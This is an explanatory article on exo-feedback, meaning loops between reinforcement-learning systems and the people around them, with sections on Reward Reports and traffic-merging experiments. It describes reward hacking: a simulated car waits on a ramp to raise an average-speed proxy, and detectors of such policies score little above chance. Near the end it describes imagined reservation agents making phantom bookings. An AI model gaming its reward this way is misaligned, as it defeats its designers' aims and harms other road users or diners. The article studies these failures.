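# Exo-feedback: how optimised AI systems and the people around them change each other

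## What exo-feedback is

Exo-feedback, short for exogenous feedback, is a loop between an AI system and the society around it. The system changes how people and institutions behave, and their new behaviour changes the conditions in which the system operates. For example, a news site might use software that recommends the articles readers seem most likely to click on. Editors see which headlines do well and write more like them, so the software is soon choosing from a different mix of articles than its designers planned for.

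The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues introduced it in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper that UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2022. The same four people and a fifth explained it to a wider audience in *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022), published on a Berkeley research blog on 29 April. The five also wrote a research paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), whose 2023 version applies the idea to chatbots.

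Researchers disagree about what designers should do about these loops. Some want a running record, called a Reward Report, of what a system optimises and what has happened since its release. Others hope to model people's reactions mathematically, and a third group would build systems that gain nothing from changing people.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A household thermostat illustrates the terms. The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. An *action* is something the system can do, here running the furnace or leaving it off. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the system uses to pick an action based on what it observes. After each action, the system receives a *reward*, a number the designer defines, such as one point for every minute within half a degree of the target. An algorithm then searches for the policy that collects the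 most reward.

The *specification* is the designer's choice of states, observations, actions and rewards. It covers a small part of the *domain*, which is the real setting. A thermostat's domain includes the residents, their clothes, their windows and the local electricity grid.

The algorithm usually gives later rewards less weight. It adds up r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward equals one, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 gives a *planning horizon* of about a hundred steps. For a thermostat that acts once a minute, that is an hour and forty minutes, far too short to include a resident changing her habits over a winter. A horizon can be too short or too long. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues imagine an automated car with too short a horizon, which brakes hard just before each stop sign and makes the drivers around it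 defensive. If the horizon is too long, the car may crawl along to save fuel and enrage them.

The last ingredient is the transition rule, P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. Two assumptions usually go with it. The first is memorylessness, meaning that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state. The second, which matters more here, is that the rule stays the same whichever policy the system follows. A good policy leads to different states from a bad one, but the transition probabilities for each state and action don't change. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) describes this static environment as an assumption of the classic framework, and gives traffic routing and recommendation as applications in which it fails.

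### Three kinds of feedback in one thermostat

The white paper's taxonomy has three parts, and the thermostat illustrates them all.

Control feedback is the oldest idea. A sensor reads the temperature, the policy switches the furnace on or off, the room warms or cools, and the sensor reads the temperature again. *Physical AI* (2026) traces the study of such loops to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948. In the simplest design, proportional control, the heat supplied equals K × (target − reading), where K is a constant. If the target is 20 degrees, the furnace supplies 2K when the reading is 18 and K when it is 19. During a cold snap, the furnace supplies more heat without anyone's intervention, but the rule does not change.

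Behavioural feedback does change the rule. A smart thermostat can use its own temperature records to adjust K, for instance by heating more aggressively in winter. Those records come from what earlier versions of the policy did, so each version helps produce the data used to adjust the next.

In exo-feedback, the household changes. Lambert and colleagues suggest that in a home with a new temperature pattern, other appliances might use more electricity, and residents might dress differently and change their routines. Those changes could then affect the temperature the thermostat measures, over a much longer period than the control loop takes.

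Gilbert and colleagues set out the taxonomy in a table, to which the last column here adds the thermostat:

| Type of feedback | Channel | Effect on the dynamics | Part of the specification | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Agent and environment | Reaction | Actions | The furnace responds to the current reading |
| Behavioural | Exploring and exploiting | Evaluation | Rewards | Past readings lead to a new heating rule |
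| Exogenous | Environment and domain | Drift | States, observations | Residents' habits change, and with them the way the house heats |

"Exploring and exploiting" means choosing between trying something new and repeating what has worked. "Drift" means that the environment gradually stops behaving as the designer specified.

The sources define exo-feedback more loosely than the table suggests. In the white paper's thermostat passage, finer control over heating changes what people regard as a comfortable home and the electrical load of buildings, towns and regions, but the passage doesn't describe these changes affecting the thermostat in turn. Lambert and colleagues add that return effect, without which the example would not be feedback in the engineering sense. They also write that exo-feedback is "by definition difficult for a designer to predict", which is an odd condition to include in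 a definition because a loop that somebody foresaw would still be a loop. How far designers can foresee such loops is better treated as an open empirical question.

The word "exogenous" can also mislead, because much of the technical literature uses it for things that a system's actions do *not* influence. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it that way, with customer demand in stock control as an example. In "exo-feedback" it means outside the designer's specification, and the concept is about the system's influence on things outside that specification.

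Exo-feedback is not necessarily harmful. When Meta released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot in 2022, the designers planned to share data on its performance so that other researchers could make later systems safer. Gilbert and colleagues count this as a constructive form of exogenous feedback in their Reward Reports paper.

### The loop in symbols

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) provides a suitable notation for exo-feedback. It extends performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they are later judged on, to systems that make a sequence of decisions. The fixed transition rule P(s′|s,a) becomes P_π(s′|s,a) and the reward r becomes r_π, where the subscript π shows that both depend on the policy in use. In one of the paper's examples, an automated car's presence changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so the car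 ends up in different traffic from what its designers had in mind.

Written out, the loop runs:

P₀ → π → P_π → π′ → P_π′ → …

A designer starts from the world as it was, P₀, and finds a policy π that does well in it. After deployment, the participants (the people who share the domain with the system) notice π and adjust, and P₀ becomes P_π. The same action in the same state now gets different results. If the designer trains a new policy π′ on the new data, people adjust again. The designer forecast the reward that π earns under P₀, but the system actually gets the reward that π earns under P_π. The gap between the two measures how much the participants' response changed the system's performance.

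A made-up case shows where the subscript comes from. Suppose that ten minutes of heating take a room from 18 to 19 degrees with probability 0.9 if the window is shut and 0.3 if it is open. At first the residents keep the window shut. The new policy keeps the bedroom warm all night, they find it stuffy, and after a few weeks the window is open half the time. The probability is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. In general, let z stand for whatever the specification omits about the participants, and let μ_π(z|s) be how common each habit is in state s once people have grown used to π. Then

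P_π(s′|s,a) = Σ_z P(s′|s,a,z) μ_π(z|s).

The mix of habits has changed, but the physics, P(s′|s,a,z), has not, and an open window still cools a room as much as it did before. So exo-feedback exists relative to a specification, which is why "states, observations" is in the last row of the table. A window sensor would bring the draught within reach of control feedback, but not the residents' reasons for opening the window.

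In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues allow that a designer could in principle keep adding sensors until nothing remained outside the system. They doubt this would work in practice, because the observations would have to be rich enough and the planning horizon long enough. The white paper describes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learning programs share one environment, as one such attempt, because the system learns from other parties' responses.

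P_π is a simplification because it makes people seem to respond at once and completely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the current policy. This is closer to how residents take up a new habit. When people respond gradually, early measurements can understate the eventual change.

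### Why a model that nobody retrains can still cause it

In the chain above, the step from P_π to π′ requires retraining. The step from π to P_π can happen without retraining because it depends on how people respond, and they can respond to a fixed rule as readily as to a changing one.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops in automated decision-making by the component that a decision feeds back into. In what the paper calls the machine-learning model loop, decisions affect the model through new training data. In other loops, decisions change who applies or takes part, what those people are like, or what the system can measure about them. The paper's example of a change in who takes part is a voice assistant that understands non-native speakers less well. If those speakers stop using it, its user base changes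 even though the model stays the same. Retraining on the remaining users could then make the model even worse for the people who left.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small numerical model. A viewer's attention span in the next period is half the present span plus the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If every video has quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If a fixed policy then shows only videos of quality 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1, because the viewer still has the old attention span. As that span shrinks, watch time falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and eventually 0.5, even though the policy stays the same. A one-period test would therefore find a loss of 1 instead of the eventual 1.5, underestimating it by a third. The equations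 are a teaching example, and Dean and colleagues did not fit them to real viewers.

Chatbots are the obvious current example of exo-feedback. Their developers may keep a model's parameters fixed between releases, which makes it what Gilbert and colleagues call "technically static" in the Reward Reports paper. But its effects on web search and on how people write still accumulate.

### Distribution shift, side effects and Goodhart's law

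Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with exo-feedback.

*Distribution shift* is a change between the data a system learned from and the data it receives later, whatever the cause. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that researchers define the term inconsistently. They proposed tying it to a change in at least one of five components: the starting conditions, the way the system observes, the way it carries out its policy, the transition rule or the reward. An ageing temperature sensor or new loft insulation would be enough. Wibowo and colleagues also point out that an updated policy may reach situations that its training data covered poorly, so that the data differ although the environment has not changed. Exo-feedback is one possible cause of a shift, but a shift in the data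 is not enough to establish it. Somebody also has to show that the change happened because people responded to the system.

A *side effect* is harm that a system causes outside what its reward measures, and it need not affect the system in return. A higher electricity bill is a side effect of a thermostat trained only on comfort. If the residents react to the bill by shutting off half the rooms, and this changes how the house heats, the side effect has become part of an exo-feedback loop. Lambert and colleagues give the example of an automated car with sensors trained only on the road surface, which shifts the burden of safety onto pedestrians. This side effect also becomes part of a loop once pedestrians respond by crossing elsewhere, because that changes the traffic the car drives in.

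*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The white paper links it to exo-feedback because people who know the target can learn to respond strategically. But the law can hold even when nobody responds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the true goal G plus an error, so choosing the highest M partly selects for large errors. With normally distributed errors the damage is slight, but when extreme errors are common enough, maximising M can make G worse. Exo-feedback can also occur without Goodhart's law. For example, drivers may leave a larger gap behind a car that brakes early, which need not make any measure less useful.

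Most rewards are *proxy rewards*, measures that stand in for what the designers want. For example, designers who want satisfied viewers may train a system to increase watch time. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well on its proxy reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For instance, a simulated automated car that earns points for the average speed of traffic hacks its reward if it waits on a motorway ramp because merging would lower that average.

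## How reward hacking affects other road users

When an automated car hacks its reward by waiting on a motorway ramp, it holds up the people behind it. Gilbert and colleagues expect the consequences to go further. They write in the white paper that reward hacking could produce exo-feedback that is "unstable or undesirable", even if designers have successfully optimised control and behavioural feedback. They reason that a reward only works as intended if its surroundings stay much the same. That is a poor assumption where many parties share a space, want different things and disagree about what good behaviour is. In that passage, they illustrate reward hacking with a robot in a maze and offer no experiment involving other people. The closest experiments come from a traffic simulator.

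### The blocked ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four simulated tasks and trained policies on nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards. In one of the traffic tasks, cars on a ramp merge into a busy motorway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A trained policy sets the acceleration of the remaining cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead of and behind each one.

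The true aim is a short average commute without much speeding up and slowing down. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Some invented numbers show how the two measures can differ. Suppose there are twenty cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all twenty-one travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other twenty can travel at 22, and the average is 20 × 22 / 21, or about 21. Stopping therefore scores higher than merging, as it does whenever the motorway cars together gain more speed than the ramp car gives up. The stopped car's commute keeps getting longer while it waits, but one stationary car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount.

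Pan and colleagues found that cars controlled by small neural networks merged and slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The switch was abrupt, so testing a small model would have given a designer little warning of how a larger one would behave. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in the traffic simulator, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. Only five of the nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward, however. The other four included a traffic reward that merely gave too little weight to acceleration.

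The researchers tested whether three automatic detectors could catch the bad policies. One researcher labelled 23 policies for this task and judged seven problematic. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a small model that people had checked. Its score was how often it would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the detectors scored 53, 55 and 71. These figures are rough because there were only seven problematic policies and one labeller, but they give no reason to rely on such a monitor.

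*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured how much worse the blocked ramp is than ordinary driving, represented by a policy that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Numbers closer to zero mean shorter commutes.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 |
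| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with the best penalty for departing from human driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Rewarding average speed in training produced a result about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the best penalty, the policy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement over human-like driving that came from training on the true reward.

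The penalty works because average speed is a decent measure of traffic flow as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues found that under human-like driving it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues, who calculated the correlation from the driving of their own policies, found it negative for this task. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a designer thinking about normal traffic has no occasion to notice what the proxy rewards there. The penalised objective is

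J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base).

J is the proxy reward that policy π collects, μ_π is the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action, and μ_base is the same for human-like driving. χ² measures the distance between μ_π and μ_base, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. If a human-like driver spends a thousandth of the time stopped on the ramp and the trained policy spends half, χ² over just those two situations, stopped and not stopped, is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 − 1, or about 249. The more common KL divergence would be about 2.8, so χ² penalises behaviour that is rare in human-like driving far more heavily. On the ramp, the choice of measure mattered little, since the best result with KL was −1.25.

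The results depended heavily on the size of λ. At half the best value, the median was still good at −1.35, but the standard deviation across the five runs rose to 30, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best value, the median was −54. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose λ by looking at the true reward, which designers don't have in practice. Their alternative trains the policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. On the same traffic task and four others, their policies did better than the earlier method on these worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward.

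Another approach is to correct the designer's faulty proxy reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this using preferences between pairs of recorded runs. On benchmark tasks from Pan and colleagues, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone. There are now several promising remedies for the blocked ramp as an optimisation problem.

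### Why the ramp is only half of a loop

The other drivers in this simulator follow a fixed rule. A driver behind the stopped car waits. She doesn't sound her horn, squeeze past on the hard shoulder or take a different ramp the next morning. In the notation of the previous section, the mix of habits μ_π(z|s) is the same for every policy π, so P_π equals P₀. The experiments therefore show delay moving from the motorway to the people on the ramp although nobody adapts, which makes the blocked ramp a side effect. Even the −0.93 for training on the true reward is a forecast only for drivers who never react to the car.

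More recent merging research often has the same limit. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), the surrounding cars again follow the Intelligent Driver Model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) draws each surrounding driver's style at random, which better tests whether the autonomous car can cope with different people. But the draw doesn't depend on how the autonomous car has been driving, so it can't show people changing in response.

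Adaptation might also make a bad policy look better. Suppose real drivers learned to avoid the blocked ramp. The queue would shrink, the motorway would stay fast, and the average commute of the cars still on this stretch of road would improve. But that average would not include the time lost by the drivers who had moved to other roads.

### A loop with the drivers' response put in

The following example is invented, and its only purpose is to supply the missing step. An automated car keeps a gap of g seconds to the car in front. Other drivers notice the gap and cut into it k times per 100 km, where

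k = 2 + 4(g − 1).

When the car leaves a gap of one second, there are two cut-ins, and each further second of gap brings four more. The company retrains the car on its driving records. Each cut-in suddenly leaves the car too close to somebody, so retraining on more cut-ins makes its policy more cautious. After k cut-ins, the next gap is 1 + 0.1k seconds.

When the gap is 1 second, the drivers make 2 cut-ins, and retraining then lengthens the gap to 1.20 seconds. The longer gap leads to 2.8 cut-ins, so the next retraining sets it to 1.28 seconds, and so on. The table shows the results of this rule and two variants.

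| Rule for the next gap | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.1k | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.31 | settles at 1.33 | 0.4 |
| 1 + 0.3k | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.32 | 3.18 | keeps growing | 1.2 |
| 1 − 0.1k | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | settles at 0.86 | −0.4 |

*Loop gain* is the size of the change that returns after one round, divided by the change that started it. Under the first rule, lengthening the gap by 0.1 seconds brings 0.4 extra cut-ins, and retraining on those lengthens the gap by another 0.04 seconds. The loop gain is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, which is also the product of the two sensitivities, 4 and 0.1. Each round adds 0.4 times what the last one added, so a first-round increase of 0.2 seconds eventually settles at 0.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or a third of a second. The feedback therefore makes the total increase two-thirds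 larger than the first round's.

With 0.3 in place of 0.1, the loop gain is 1.2 and the loop is unstable, meaning that each increase is bigger than the one before (0.60, then 0.72, then 0.86). A real gap would eventually stop growing, because the straight-line relationships can hold only over a limited range and drivers run out of reasons to change lanes. But it could move far from anything the designers tested before it stopped.

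Under the third rule, a company closes the gap to deter cut-ins. This reverses the sign of the response, so the gap overshoots and then oscillates by smaller and smaller amounts. It settles below one second, with fewer cut-ins but less room to brake.

Under the second rule, the gap keeps growing even if the car holds it perfectly (control feedback) and retraining picks the right gap for the cut-ins on record (behavioural feedback). Gilbert and colleagues' claim is therefore coherent, at least as a possibility, because the instability comes from the drivers' sensitivity multiplied by that of the retraining. The company chooses only the retraining's sensitivity. In principle it could estimate the product from the first two rounds, since (1.28 − 1.20)/(1.20 − 1.00) = 0.4, but on a real road, weather, new road layouts and slow changes of habit would make the estimate less precise. Performative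 prediction has general theorems about when repeated retraining settles, but finding out how often people cut in on actual automated cars requires road data.

### Loops without reward hacking

The cut-in example doesn't involve reward hacking. The same is true of Gilbert and colleagues' example of two cars with badly chosen planning horizons, because neither car's behaviour depends on a flaw in what the designer rewards.

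Suppose the car that brakes hard at each stop sign makes ten decisions a second and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its planning horizon is then about ten steps, or one second, and at 50 km/h it covers 14 metres in that time. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 32 metres. At that distance the sign is 2.3 seconds away, and a penalty for running it counts for only about 9 per cent of its full value. By the time the penalty is large enough to affect the car's decisions, hard braking may be the only way to stop. With the same reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is ten seconds, or 139 metres, which is more than enough distance to brake gently. For exo-feedback, the important effect of hard braking is other drivers' defensive reaction, rather than the wear on the brakes.

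If too long a horizon makes a car drive slowly, drivers stuck behind it may overtake angrily and squeeze in ahead, exposing it to more abrupt manoeuvres than it met in training. Retraining on records of those manoeuvres could make the car even slower and lead to more angry overtaking.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy, such as ordinary human driving. By this definition, a slow, economical car that beats human drivers on everything its designers wanted is not reward hacking. It could still change how the people around it drive. One could call such a car's reward faulty because it doesn't penalise annoying other people, but "faulty reward" would then cover any outcome that somebody dislikes. Eliminating reward hacking would therefore remove one cause of harmful loops and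 leave others in place.

### Repairing the reward

The obvious way to discourage a car from stopping indefinitely on the ramp is to reward it for merging or penalise it for blocking others. Recent papers on merging use several rewards and penalties of this kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* gives a completed merge 30 per cent of the weight in its reward for cars that don't crash. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the total time that vehicles spend below a minimum speed. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises a car whose actions lengthen the queues on the motorway before the merge or in the acceleration lane.

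The weights in a reward determine how much other drivers' delays count. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey, describes a reward that adds the average speed in the merging area and subtracts a multiple of the queue on the ramp. Suppose blocking the ramp raises average speed by 2 metres per second and speed has a weight of 1. If the penalty is 0.1 per queuing car, blocking produces a net gain until twenty cars are waiting. At 0.5 per car, the gain disappears at four. Someone has to choose how much delay on the ramp to accept for a faster motorway, and the system will optimise for that choice.

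What the reward covers also matters. Z-Merge counts queues in two named places, so the car is not penalised for a queue that forms further back, say on the streets leading to the ramp. Pan and colleagues tested a related mistake by rewarding speed only near the merge, and labelled nine of 16 policies problematic. The minimum-speed penalty does not apply to a car that crawls along just above the minimum. A bonus for completing the merge rewards the automated car's own trip and does not directly account for what happens to anyone else.

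Adding a penalty for making other drivers brake to the average-speed reward, without also penalising waiting, would give the car more reason to stop on the ramp. Merging forces motorway drivers to brake, and a car that never leaves the ramp disturbs none of them.

Designers can catch some of these mistakes before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks, applied them to driving rewards from published research and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. One check is whether the reward ranks pairs of trips as people would. The average-speed reward fails this check because it ranks a trip where the car stops above one where it merges. Another is to calculate how often a car could crash before the reward favoured not driving at all. For instance, a reward of 1 per kilometre and −100 per crash makes driving worthwhile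 as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 km, a crash rate nobody would accept. A third is to look for attributes that people care about but the reward omits.

These checks take little effort and are worth doing, but the last one depends on which concerns people think to raise. Using a language model doesn't remove that difficulty. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked one to write rewards for three tasks, including highway driving, and scored them by how closely they reproduced the correct ranking of 500 recorded runs. Even an extremely detailed description of the goal often produced a reward no better aligned than one written without any description. Their own method did better. It has two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might want and turn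 it into measurable features. The features are then weighted using preferences between imagined outcomes. But the discussion keeps only goals that the system's observations can measure, so it would miss a commuter who now takes another road unless somebody had already decided to record her route.

A repair therefore covers only the effects that someone thought of and found a way to measure. To address changes in other people's behaviour, it also needs a training environment in which those changes happen. A company could add a penalty for each time another driver cuts in front of the car, but if its simulated drivers cut in equally often however the car has driven before, the car can't learn from the penalty which of its habits make cutting in more likely.

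## The view that designers cannot specify people's reactions in advance

Simulated drivers who changed their habits would fill this gap, but only if somebody knew how real drivers change theirs. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that designers can know this before release. They want designers to keep a running record of what a system does and how people react, so that somebody can correct the system. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the harder a system exploits people's past behaviour, the sooner people stop behaving that way. They want to change both how developers test AI systems and the rules and institutions around those systems.

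### Why a wider specification may not be enough

Gilbert and colleagues conclude in the Reward Reports paper that exo-feedback is "fundamentally unavoidable in practice", because they doubt that a real system could observe enough or look far enough ahead to plan for people's reactions.

Another reason, Gilbert and colleagues argue in the white paper, is that a longer planning horizon requires new flows of information, which can open the system to new kinds of exo-feedback. Suppose a company wants its automated cars to anticipate which roads commuters will take, so it buys location data from their phones. Some commuters find out and turn off tracking. By adding route choice to the specification, the company has caused a reaction that the specification does not cover.

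This argument makes it likely that designers will always leave something out, but it doesn't show that they can't foresee the reactions that matter most. In the cut-in example, the company could use rough estimates of two sensitivities to work out whether the loop gain was nearer to 0.4 or to 1.2, and so whether the gap would settle, without knowing why each driver changes lanes. Gilbert and colleagues assume that designers often can't cover *all* the dynamics of a domain, which is compatible with covering the most important ones.

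### What goes into a Reward Report

Developers write model cards, which describe a trained model. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards would not be enough, because the cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expect of it, and what evidence would count against those expectations. A Reward Report covers these points in six parts.

| Part | What the designers record | What it can tell participants |
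|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to reach them | Whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the planning horizon, performance and oversight metrics, known failures | What the designers watch but do not reward |
| Institutional interface | Agencies, stakeholders, explanations, recourse | Whose interests count, and how to contest a decision |
| Implementation | Reward, environment, measurements, algorithm, data, limitations | Which reactions the designers left out of scope |
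| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | Whether the system has behaved unexpectedly |
| System maintenance | Schedule, update triggers, changelog | Which events reopen the report |

An oversight metric is a quantity that the designers monitor but leave out of the reward, and they have to explain why they left it out. The omission can be sensible, because a metric is a better check on a system that hasn't been trained to raise it.

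The designers also list the dynamics that they treat as drift. For an automated car trained among simulated drivers with fixed habits, the list should include changes in how often people cut in, because the training ignores them. Whoever monitors the car can then watch for these changes, even though the list doesn't predict what drivers will do.

Update triggers are events that reopen the report ahead of schedule, such as an oversight metric crossing a safety threshold or a group using its power to demand an audit. The changelog records what the designers then changed and why. In their report on the BlenderBot 3 chatbot, Gilbert and colleagues add that designers should write down how they expect the system to behave after each planned change, and check those expectations at the next update. A Reward Report used this way contains forecasts as well as a history, and a collection of these reports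 would show how often designers had foreseen people's reactions.

A dated statement of intent also helps people judge a system's outcomes later. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people can call almost any harmful outcome "unintended" afterwards if nobody stated the intention beforehand. He also argues that an AI system can change the values by which people later judge it, which he calls performative target shift. For example, if drivers slowly come to accept long waits at junctions, a satisfaction survey may not reveal that anything has changed, but the first version of a Reward Report would still contain the old standard.

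### The report on an invented traffic controller

The appendix to the Reward Reports paper contains a complete report on an invented deployment that borrows from Project Flow, a real test bed for automated cars that smooth traffic. In the example, a central controller manages a stretch of California's State Route 24 where cars leave for Telegraph Avenue, near the border of Oakland and Berkeley. It sends lane and acceleration advice to automated cars that sign up, and their steadier driving reduces stop-and-go waves in the traffic around them. The state transport department, Caltrans, runs the controller in coordination with the two cities.

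The reward at each moment is

r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α Σ max(h_max − h_i, 0).

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic, v_des is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and h_i is the time gap in front of automated car i. The controller loses reward when a gap falls below h_max, which is one second, and α, the weight on this penalty, is 0.1. Suppose traffic moves at 20 metres per second and four automated cars each follow at half a second. The reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 19.8. If all four cars widened their gaps to one second, the reward would rise by only 0.2, the same as if traffic sped up by 0.2 metres per second. The formula does not include diesel vehicles or the streets beyond the exit.

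Caltrans switches the controller on in January 2021. It agrees to meet the two cities about every six weeks and to retrain the controller after each meeting. By 14 February the controller is earning less reward than it did in simulation. Engineers conclude that the 500-metre simulated road was too short for realistic traffic waves to form, and extend it to 800 metres. This appears to solve the problem.

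On 1 April, Caltrans tells the cities that the controller is holding up diesel vehicles near the exit. Accidents and complaints from drivers have not increased, so officials leave the reward alone and add diesel throughput and diesel congestion to the oversight metrics. By 15 May both have fallen significantly. On 12 June the cities call an emergency meeting because residents near Emeryville, to the west, are complaining about diesel vehicles on their streets. They report much more noise and slightly worse air. Officials review the changelog and conclude that the controller has discouraged diesel vehicles from using the exit. They set up a Diesel Vehicle Taskforce and give it two regular meetings to recommend changes. The report ends before the problem is solved.

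The February correction had nothing to do with exo-feedback. The engineers had found that the simulated drivers matched real traffic data from 2019, and changed only the length of the road. The diesel problem is different because drivers changed their routes, which left the controller managing a different mix of vehicles. This makes the May figures hard to interpret. Less diesel congestion could mean the controller was treating diesel vehicles better. Since throughput had also fallen, it was more likely that diesel vehicles had gone elsewhere, but no oversight metric covered the residential streets.

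The changelog helped officials connect the June complaints with something Caltrans had noticed ten weeks earlier, but officials could not tell from it in April where the diesel drivers would go. The controller couldn't have planned for this either. With a discount factor of 0.999 and five decisions a second, its planning horizon is about 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds, and the complaints came more than five months after the launch.

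Some details show weaknesses in the format. The list of update triggers ranges from collisions to changes in city government but omits complaints from residents, which led to the emergency meeting. One part of the report dates the first record of the diesel problem to the February version, but the changelog dates it to April. Officials are considering either retraining the controller to behave better around diesel vehicles or asking for a local law restricting those vehicles on Emeryville's streets. Caltrans can't pass such a law, so even a perfect report might describe problems that the operator has no power to fix.

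### Reports on real systems

Gilbert and colleagues invented both the problem and its record, so the example shows how the format works but doesn't test it. Their examples from real systems with human users contain much less about people's reactions.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote their report on BlenderBot 3 from Meta's public documents and correspondence with the designers. The report's entry on how Meta measured the reward is blank. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the chatbot, and by January 2023 the designers had neither specified what would prompt a new report nor updated the system. Users reacted positively to only about 4 per cent of the chatbot's messages and flagged even fewer as faulty. Gilbert and colleagues therefore warn that the chatbot could be far worse than the feedback indicates.

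The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that University of Minnesota researchers launched in 1997, has a different limitation. Gilbert and colleagues expect users' tastes to change, but think outside causes are more likely to change them than the site's own recommendations. The site's data are too coarse to check this. They record when a user rates a film, which may be long after she watched it, so researchers can't easily tell whether a recommendation came first. The Reward Report discloses this limitation but doesn't supply the missing data.

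Neither report describes a loop that somebody later corrected. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection that others could contribute to, but it is unclear how many organisations have kept a Reward Report since 2023, or whether any Reward Report has led to a correction.

Companies have reasons not to keep a candid report. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues hope that outsiders will audit the reports and contest design choices in court. The April entry records that the operator knew about a problem and left the reward unchanged. A plaintiff would look for such an entry, so a company's lawyers would probably prefer vaguer wording. A detailed report could also cause exo-feedback. If a video platform published the exact weights in its reward, creators could make videos to fit them. Companies could use this risk as a convenient excuse for secrecy, but it is real. A company could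 reduce it by filing the full report with a regulator and publishing a shorter version.

Gilbert and colleagues recommend that Reward Reports become part of the external oversight of algorithms in safety-critical domains, read by trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations. Regulators could then insist on a report instead of relying on goodwill, but they would still have trouble noticing what a company had chosen not to measure.

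### The argument that optimisation undermines itself

Trivedi and colleagues begin by imagining a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done well on its own objective.

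Trivedi and colleagues blame what they call a solipsistic approach to AI, in which developers train and test a system as if the world would not respond to it. The researchers define "superintelligence" as an extremely capable solver of tasks, and they expect greater capability to make the problem worse.

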